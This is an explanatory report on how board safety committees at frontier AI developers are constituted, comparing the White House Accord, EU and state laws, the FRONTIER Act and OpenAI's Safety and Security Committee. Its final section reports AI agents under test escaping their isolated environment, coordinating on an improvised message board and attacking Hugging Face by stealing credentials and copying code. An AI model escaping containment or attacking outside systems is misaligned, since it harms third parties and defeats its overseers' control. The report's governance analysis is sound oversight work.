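# Independence, minimum membership and remediation rules for AI developers' board safety committees

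## What is a board safety committee, and what must rules for one settle?

A board safety committee is a small group of a company's directors who oversee the safety and security of the AI models the company builds. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) committed to giving an independent board committee this job in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("the Accord"). According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the one-page document does not specify how the committee should work or how it must respond if an audit finds a serious problem. The Accord also sets no test of independence and no minimum number of members. Company law and securities regulation have addressed similar gaps before, mostly for committees that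 oversee accounts, and much of the vocabulary for discussing safety committees comes from those rules.

### What a board does, and what it can hand to a committee

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which is responsible for how the company is run. Delaware law governs a large share of big American companies, and under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, executives do most of the managing, under the board's direction. The board chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them, sets long-term strategy, and oversees the executives.

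*The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, describes two duties that directors owe the company and its shareholders, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself. It includes a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the laws that regulate it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them. Care means obtaining the material information before deciding, and reading critically what management supplies. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. A board that approved the release of a dangerous model could ordinarily expect the same protection, provided it had informed itself and broken no law. Courts therefore focus much more on who made a decision and how they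 made it than on its substance, which is one reason the committee's membership matters.

A full board meets too rarely to follow every subject closely, so it delegates some work to committees. A Delaware board may set up committees of one or more directors, and a committee may exercise nearly all of the board's powers, as far as the resolution that created it or the company's bylaws allow. It may not change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote, such as a merger. A safety committee could therefore have the power to stop a model release, depending on the wording of its resolution.

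The same provision does not require committee members to be independent or to have expertise, and it allows a committee of one. Delaware is stricter about conflicts of interest. When a director or controlling shareholder has a stake in a deal, one way to gain protection from lawsuits is to have the deal approved by a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. Releasing a model is not normally such a deal, even if everyone making the decision stands to gain from it.

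### Three bodies that are easily confused with it

Most frontier developers also have a safety team inside management. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. People on a management team work for the executives who can overrule them, whereas directors have authority over the chief executive, at least formally. A committee can include both managers and directors, as OpenAI's did when it was first formed in 2024 with several of the company's technical heads as members. OpenAI announced an independent board committee later that year in its *Update on safety and security practices*.

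An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or safeguards under an agreement with the developer. In November 2026 the evaluation company Apollo Research described one such arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. Six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, and could explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on their work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its assessors would receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and would choose which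 employees Apollo could speak to.

That objection to evaluators also shows what a board committee can add. Managers set the terms of an evaluator's access, but the board directs the managers, so a committee with the right powers could widen that access or hire a different evaluator. It could not easily do the evaluator's work, because six specialists on site for four months will probably learn far more about a model than a few part-time directors can.

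An advisory ethics board is a panel of outsiders, typically academics and former officials, whom a company asks for opinions. The company can ignore the advice or dissolve the panel. Under Delaware's statute, a board committee consists of directors, so an advisory panel cannot exercise the board's powers as a committee can, and serving on one does not impose a director's duties.

### Terms from company and securities law

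An independent director has no ties to management, or to other interests that a rule names, that could bias their judgment. The exact meaning depends on the test. The federal test for audit committees, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, has two main parts. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. A member also may not be an affiliate, which roughly means someone who controls the company or is controlled by it.

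A company's audit committee oversees its accounts and the outside accountants who check them. In companies listed on an American exchange, the committee must appoint, pay and supervise the auditor, so that managers do not choose who checks their figures. It can also hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate for them. The audit committee is the main legal model for a board safety committee, and outside evaluators of AI systems have a role much like the auditor's.

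Listing standards are the governance rules a company must meet for its shares to trade on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq. They cover the make-up of the board and its committees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, approved both exchanges' proposals on board composition and director independence on 4 November 2003, according to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*.

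Rule 10A-3 is the SEC rule behind the audit committee requirements. Congress ordered it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains that the rule directs the exchanges to prohibit the listing of any company that does not comply. The rule therefore does not apply to a company that never lists its securities.

A cure period is the time a company has to restore a committee that no longer meets its composition rules before a penalty follows. Rule 10A-3 requires exchanges to give companies an opportunity to fix a defect before delisting them. If a member stops being independent for reasons outside that member's reasonable control, the rule also lets exchanges allow the member to stay until the next annual shareholders' meeting or for one year, whichever comes first, provided the company notifies the exchange.

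A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. A controlled company is one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The exchanges exempt controlled companies from some of their listing standards, but voting control also matters in companies whose shares aren't listed.

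### Two meanings of "remediation"

"Remediation" means different things in AI safety and in corporate governance. Under the Accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", where the issues are faults in models or in the controls around them. In the law of board committees, the fault is in the committee itself, such as an empty seat or a member who has taken a consulting fee. Rule 10A-3 covers this second kind of fault when it gives companies an opportunity to "cure any defects".

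Engineers fix a faulty model by retraining it or tightening its monitoring, while a board or its shareholders fill a vacant seat. Anyone with a list of directors can easily check whether the seat is still vacant, but specialists may argue for months over whether the model still has a fault.

This report is mainly about remediation of the committee itself, and covers remediation of models only where the two are connected. A committee that lacks members or independence may leave nobody with the authority to insist that managers fix a model. However, even a full and independent committee can accept a bad fix.

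### Five questions and an invented developer

Suppose a frontier developer called Northmoor is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It has no listed shares, and its founder holds 60% of the votes. Its board has seven directors: the founder, the finance chief, two partners in venture capital funds that invested early, and three outsiders. The outsiders make up the safety committee. Its chair is a computer scientist, and the other two members are a former nuclear plant regulator and the former head of a hospital group. The board resolved that the committee should have three independent members, who would review the safety report on every major model before release.

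Northmoor plans to release its next model on a Monday. The Monday before, the former nuclear regulator resigns to join the company that supplies Northmoor with computing power. The committee has just received an outside evaluator's report with one unresolved finding: Northmoor's monitoring misses some of the model's attempts to get around its restrictions. Northmoor now has a week to deal with a defect in its committee and another in its model.

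Under Delaware law, the two remaining members can still meet. Unless the company's own documents set another number, a quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on the committee, and a decision needs a majority of those present. When the committee had three members, two made a quorum, and two could outvote the third if all attended. Now that it has two, both must attend and agree. A tie would block a release that needs the committee's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. Northmoor's resolution requires only a review, so the effect of a tie is unclear. If one more member resigned, the last could meet and decide alone.

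The rules must settle who qualifies for the empty seat. The quickest replacement is one of the venture capital partners, who already knows the company. She has never taken a fee from Northmoor, but her fund owns 12% of its shares and would gain from a release on schedule. She might well pass an independence test based only on fees and control, but would fail one based on who profits from the release.

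The rules must settle how many members the committee needs. Two careful directors may review a safety report as well as three, but the member who left was the only one with experience of regulating a dangerous technology. A rule that only counts members could treat the committee as complete once the fund partner joins, even though it still lacks that experience.

The rules must also settle what Northmoor has to disclose, and to whom. The company knows about the vacancy on the first Monday, but its employees, its customers and the evaluator whose finding is still open may not. Rule 10A-3 requires a listed company to notify its exchange promptly after an executive officer becomes aware of a material breach of the audit committee requirements, but Northmoor has no exchange to notify.

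A rule must set how long the company has to fix the defect, and whether it may release a model during that cure period. Finding a good director can take months, and a cure period that long would run far past the release. A one-week period would push the board towards appointing the fund partner.

The hardest of the five questions is who enforces the rules. The penalty for breaking audit committee rules is the loss of a stock exchange listing, and Northmoor is not listed. Its founder also has more than enough votes to remove directors. Under Delaware's default rule, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove directors with or without cause, with exceptions for boards with staggered terms and companies with cumulative voting. If the two remaining members refuse to clear the model, the founder may be able to replace them before the following Monday. Other shareholders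 could object, but most of them would also profit from an on-time release.

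## What do AI laws, commitments and proposals ask of boards?

AI laws in the United States mostly leave the make-up of a board to the company. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and penalise them for breaking it. The Accord goes further by naming a board committee, but it carries no penalty. The European Union's code of practice gives developers a reason to set up a committee but does not require one. None of the provisions described below sets a minimum number of members or a cure period for a safety committee, so none would give Northmoor a deadline for filling its empty seat.

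### The Accord

Five chief executives signed the Accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the same White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies train their own large models.

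The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes all four layers of the Accord. Under the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It must also keep its models from hacking into other systems. Under the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any issues. Under the third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses the same controls.

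The Accord's fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". Its tasks are to "oversee and receive reports from" the staff who run the controls and everyone, inside or outside the company, who audits or evaluates them, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The Accord asks nothing more of the committee, and several of the Accord's phrases are ambiguous.

The Accord uses "independent" to describe the committee rather than its members. Rule 10A-3 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. A company could read the Accord the same way, but it could also argue that an independent majority is enough, or even that any committee separate from management qualifies. The Accord also doesn't specify which interests a member must be independent of, so it is unclear whether Northmoor's fund partner would be eligible.

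"The board of directors" is also ambiguous, because the Accord does not specify whether the committee belongs on the board of the company that builds the models or on that of its parent. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and OpenAI's operating company has a nonprofit parent whose board includes the SSC. A chief executive also cannot create the committee by signing the Accord, since in a Delaware company that requires a board resolution.

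The committee's duties are less clear than its membership. "Receive" could mean little more than having a report delivered, though commentators have read more into it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a committee that would evaluate the reports. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, describes one that would review them and enforce the fixes. The Accord does not give the committee the means to "ensure" anything. The committee has no stated power to delay a release, choose the outside evaluator or hire its own experts, and managers have no deadline for a fix. The duty also covers only "issues identified", so a committee could fulfil its duties under the Accord even if the layers below it missed a problem.

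At Northmoor, the two remaining members could receive the evaluator's report on Monday morning and ask managers for a plan to improve the monitoring, and the company could still release the model that afternoon. It would be difficult to show that the company had broken the Accord, because it could keep a promise to remediate a fault by doing so after release.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for outside auditors and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. The committee therefore depends on reports from auditors whose independence the Accord does not define.

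### What has followed the Accord

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could eventually determine who may sit on the committee. The federal government has set up two bodies that could also determine this, though doing so is not part of either body's stated role.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. He once chaired the SEC and so knows the audit committee rules well. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing released at the launch gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton has said it will study existing law and what Congress might do, and he cited finance, where regulators and companies developed risk models together. The Force first met in the last week of October, and Baker Botts expected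 an update on its strategy within days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a report due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

The other body is the Justice Department's task force on AI, which the department announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and on the "evaluation of compliance measures". That guidance could matter to boards, because if prosecutors treated a working safety committee as a reason for leniency, they would need criteria for what counts as working, and companies would copy them. However, none of the six tasks listed in the memorandum that created the task force mentions boards.

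The Accord's signatories also accepted that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, but the next Congress may disagree with him, since Democrats won both chambers in November. A bill on frontier developers is already before the House.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with building weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

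That chapter asks each signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk among named parts of the company. The company must assign people to own the risks, to support and monitor those owners, and to provide assurance that the process works. The board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, oversees all of this. The Code presumes that a company has assigned oversight properly if it gives the job to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. Smaller companies may give the job mainly to one board member.

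A presumption is less strict than a requirement, because a developer without a committee can still argue that its arrangements are suitable, though it has more to explain than a developer with one. An existing audit committee that adds AI risk to its agenda would qualify, which could leave AI risk to directors chosen for their knowledge of accounts.

The Code does not define an independent director, set a minimum number of members or specify a period for remediation. Its wording on boards suits countries such as Germany, where the law separates the supervisory board from management. An American board usually includes the chief executive, so one of its committees could include a manager and still meet the Code's description, unless the regulator read "supervisory" strictly.

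Fines come from the AI Act, not the Code. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An empty committee seat could lead to a fine only if the Commission found that the company had breached its duties under the Act, and poor oversight might be part of that case.

### State laws and the company's own promises

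California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the company's internal governance practices, but the law does not require a board committee to be one of them. (California asked more of a single company in the California Memorandum, which includes commitments about OpenAI's SSC.)

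One provision of SB 53 applies to directors. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show that director the report. Otherwise, the whole board receives the reports, whether or not it has a safety committee.

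The more powerful provision requires a developer to comply with its own framework as well as publish it, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose Northmoor were large enough for the law to apply and had written in its framework that three independent directors would review every major model. Releasing a model after only two had reviewed it would break the framework, and arguably the law. The state could therefore enforce Northmoor's minimum of three even though the legislature never set that number.

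SB 53's weakness is that it gives every company a reason to be vague. A company that commits to a specific number can be penalized for missing it, but a promise of "appropriate board oversight" is almost impossible to break. Northmoor could also change its framework to require two members, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires a description of internal governance but sets no rules for the board's structure. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A federal law could replace all three states' laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office said Congress would "federalize" them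 under the bill she wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte.

### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The act sorts companies into tiers. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

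Section 4 of the bill sets out the duties of large developers and closely follows California's approach. Developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they put "internal governance practices" in place. Every year, an outside auditor must check compliance and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The section does not require a board committee, and the bill does not define an independent director.

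The text does set independence rules for auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. Very large developers must also hire an "independent verification organization", a body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and regulators must set rules on disclosing its funding sources. It can lose the licence if a material change compromises its independence.

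These provisions could easily be adapted for directors. A rule against financial interests would exclude Northmoor's fund partner. It might also exclude directors paid in shares, as is common at technology companies, so drafters would have to decide whether pay for board service counts as a financial interest.

The bill could still lead to a committee requirement by two routes. Within 180 days of its passage, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address internal governance. The Under Secretary could try to require a board committee and specify how many members it needs and how quickly vacancies must be filled. A developer might challenge that in court, arguing that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to reorganise boards.

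The other route is through the verification organisations, which must assess governance at least every six months and recommend corrections. One of them could recommend that a developer add independent directors. Its report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften it before the government saw it. The bill does not require the report to go to a board committee.

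The penalties are heavier than California's. A developer that violates Section 4, whether or not it is listed on a stock exchange, could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts separately. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could sue and ask a court to order compliance.

If Northmoor's framework promised a committee of three and the seat stayed empty for 60 days, the maximum penalty would be $60 million, assuming that a court treated each day as a continuing breach. Section 4 allows no grace period, even though Northmoor did not choose to lose its regulator and could hardly replace her in a day. Prosecutors could decline to sue, but a company could not count on that while it recruited a director. A cure period would constrain companies by setting a deadline for filling the seat, but here it would protect them just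 as much by sparing them penalties until then.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was still reworking the bill at the end of 2026 and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If that provision survived, a state could require a board safety committee even though Congress had not. The reported changes also include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

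### Proposals from shareholders and academics

Shareholders can press a listed company to create a committee even if no law requires one. At Amazon's 2024 annual meeting, shareholders voted down a proposal for a new board committee on AI. Such proposals are normally requests, so the board can refuse even if they pass, and they have little chance of passing where a founder controls most of the votes. The securities rules that let small investors put proposals on the ballot do not usually apply to developers without listed shares.

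Academic work on the subject is older than most of the laws. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, and his co-authors sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices for companies trying to build highly general AI, including a board risk committee, and on average the respondents agreed with every one. This is weak evidence for any single practice, because the researchers chose whom to ask, nearly half did not reply, and people asked about 50 sensible-sounding precautions may well approve of them all without having to weigh any drawbacks. The survey shows that the idea of a board committee was already familiar three years before the Accord.

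Schuett also wrote with two co-authors in 2023 about how to design an AI ethics board. They treated its duties, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources as separate choices, and did not propose one design for every company. Their work does not set a rule for directors, because such a board may be purely advisory. It is still a useful correction to the Accord, which names a committee but leaves almost all of those choices open.

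Hindustan Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without saying who would be on it or how it would work. This would be a single committee for the country, and would not set how many directors a company needs on its own board safety committee.

### Should the terms stay open?

The main argument for leaving the terms open is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls may stay relevant longer than a regulation on how to build a model. The Cato Institute similarly argues for self-regulation because companies can adapt their safeguards and choose a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one.

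This argument is persuasive for technical safeguards but much less so for committees. A test for dangerous capabilities may be obsolete in a year, but a director who owns a large stake in the company has the same conflict of interest whatever the model can do. Accounting has changed a lot since the SEC adopted Rule 10A-3 in 2003, but the rule's basic ban on consulting fees for audit committee members still makes sense.

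The variety of the companies is a better argument for flexibility. Alphabet is a listed company with many subsidiaries, OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and Northmoor has seven directors and one dominant owner. A single rule about which board must have the committee could suit one company and be useless for another. People who understand frontier models are also scarce, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A strict independence test written in haste might leave a committee of independent directors who cannot follow the evaluator's report. These are good reasons to write the rules carefully, and perhaps to allow exceptions with a public explanation, but they do not justify leaving out a definition.

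The practical objection to open terms is that nobody can tell when a company has broken them. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise, but a vague promise is hard to prove false. Courts might also look to the Accord when deciding what a careful developer does. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. This would help with committees only if courts had some agreed idea of what makes a committee adequate.

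Vagueness can hurt companies too. Cato Institute analysts, who favour the Accord's light approach, complain that the Accord leaves the government free to decide when a company has fallen short and what should follow. A developer might believe in good faith that a committee of two is enough, and an official who dislikes the company for other reasons could decide that it isn't. A fixed minimum and a fixed cure period would limit that official's discretion.

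Most independence tests cover only a director's ties to the company and its owners. A definition for safety committees may also have to consider pressure from the government, particularly when the government is a customer or has a political interest in a release. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump had lobbied it directly. The decision was not about AI safety and did not involve a safety committee, but Trump and Huang had both signed the Accord six weeks earlier.

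The table gives the five answers for each instrument. The answers for the FRONTIER Act concern the duties of large developers in Section 4 of the bill as introduced.

| Instrument | Requires a board committee? | Defines independence for directors? | Minimum number of members? | Cure period for the committee? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but a committee is one accepted way to assign oversight | No | No | No | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
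| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | No, only for auditors | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

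## What committees do AI developers have now?

No law or commitment defines a board safety committee, so the existing ones follow terms that companies chose themselves or, in OpenAI's case, negotiated with two state attorneys general. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the longest public record, and it was seriously tested in 2026 when the company's own models attacked another business. Anthropic has a committee of two, and an unusual trust elects the majority of its board. The other signatories of the Accord build their models inside much larger companies, where it is harder to tell which directors are responsible for safety.

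### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to remove him but too little support among employees and investors to keep him out. A committee that halts an important release could face the same problem.

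OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. The directors on it were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The committee could only advise, and it had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had dismantled an AI safety team only weeks earlier, and that two of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left.

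Paul Nakasone, a retired general with a background in cybersecurity, joined the SSC in June 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), and Zico Kolter followed in August. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI described his research as mostly about AI safety and the robustness of models. In September, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman and Taylor left, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

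In under four months, an OpenAI advisory group that included the chief executive became a committee of outside directors with power over releases. No law required the change, and at that point the board could have reversed it with another resolution.

### What the California Memorandum requires

OpenAI's restructuring made the arrangement harder to undo. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that could raise money more easily. State attorneys general supervise charities and their assets, so OpenAI needed at least the tacit consent of the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments. The commitments to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), referred to here as the California Memorandum.

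On safety and security issues, paragraph 8 allows OpenAI's PBC directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", whereas directors of other PBCs must balance interests. The rule also covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. If Northmoor had such a rule, its fund partner could not properly base a vote for a release on the money her fund would lose from a delay. A breach would be difficult to prove, since she could always give a different reason.

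Under paragraph 9, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the PBC's, so its members owe their duties on the committee to the nonprofit and its mission. But the models belong to the PBC, a separate company, and a committee of one company's board cannot normally give orders to another company. The Memorandum therefore requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract to the Attorney General but does not have to publish it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign run by lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, complains that outsiders therefore cannot tell which actions need the committee's approval.

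Under paragraph 10, the chair may not sit on the PBC's board, so he does not owe the PBC a director's duties. He may attend all meetings of the board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

The committee's strongest power, in paragraph 11, is to require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Without that last condition, managers could have argued that a model which passed the company's tests was outside the committee's remit. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Paragraph 11 does not say how far in advance, although paragraph 19 sets a notice period of 21 days for certain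 other decisions, including a change of control of the PBC or a change to its mission.

The California Memorandum has more detailed independence rules for the PBC's board than for the SSC. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and that the PBC's board has determined they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Paragraph 16 requires the board's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance to consist entirely of independent directors. The Memorandum has no such requirement for the SSC, and only the SSC's chair has to stay off the PBC's board. Altman sits on the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, and nothing in the Memorandum would stop him from rejoining the SSC as an ordinary member. The nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which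 sets out the committee's powers, might stop him, but it is unpublished.

The Memorandum also sets no minimum size for the committee. A committee with only a chair would satisfy it, since Delaware allows a committee of one. If Kolter resigned, the nonprofit would have to find a successor who was not on the PBC's board, but would have no deadline.

Two provisions are meant to manage the overlap between the boards. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The training is provided by outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the company that the nonprofit is supposed to oversee.

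OpenAI cannot end the California Memorandum on its own, because paragraph 27 requires both sides to consent in writing. Under paragraph 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty or cure period, so a court would have to decide the consequences of a breach by OpenAI.

### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments about the committee. The SSC stays with the nonprofit, its chair will not sit on the PBC's board, and it can halt a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission.

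Delaware and California differ most clearly in their rules on nonprofit-only directors. Delaware requires the nonprofit's board to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair, and the word "current" became important in September 2026.

OpenAI's two agreements give it two supervisors with different legal positions. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that either attorney general could intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The campaign had opposed OpenAI's original plan, which would have given the nonprofit no oversight role beyond that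 of a minority shareholder. It considered the committee's approval right the biggest improvement on that plan.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that it had often asked for more information before a final review, and that some of those requests had also delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee met no resistance when it used its authority.

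Kolter testified under oath, and a committee that existed only for show would not have formally delayed models twice. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. Managers may have complied because they respected the committee, or because the delays were short and caused little disruption. Two requests could also be too many or too few, depending on how many models reached the committee with serious problems.

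The news site TechCrunch reported that the SSC has the final say on releases, including that of Astra, the model OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026 (relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). If so, the committee allowed Astra's release less than two months after the most serious safety failure in OpenAI's history.

### The Hugging Face breach

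That failure happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part, out of roughly 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code.

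The warnings had started two months earlier. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's own reports and other published accounts:

- **12 May:** agents began communicating on an improvised message board. Some staff noticed it that month but did not grasp its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it.
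- **4 July:** the agents crashed an internal server.
- **7 July:** having patched the server, OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, before OpenAI had realised that its own models were behind it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of the early warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the breach. That is a sensible job for a board committee, but the members could end up judging their own oversight. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered when asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

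The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would have been of little use here because it does not restrain a model that causes damage during testing. But the 2024 resolution covers "model development and deployment", and the committee's approval right extends to the PBC's actions on safety and security. The decision to resume testing on 7 July needed the committee's consent if these terms are read broadly, but if they are read narrowly, it was a routine engineering decision that no director needed to see.

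A company can schedule a safety review before a planned release, but it can't schedule one for unexpected incidents during testing, and part-time directors learn of those only if someone has a duty to tell them. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether managers told the SSC about the message board or the crashed server. If they didn't, OpenAI needs firmer rules on what must go to the committee and how fast. If they did and the committee let testing continue, better reporting would not help, and the question would be whether its members had the expertise and independence to object.

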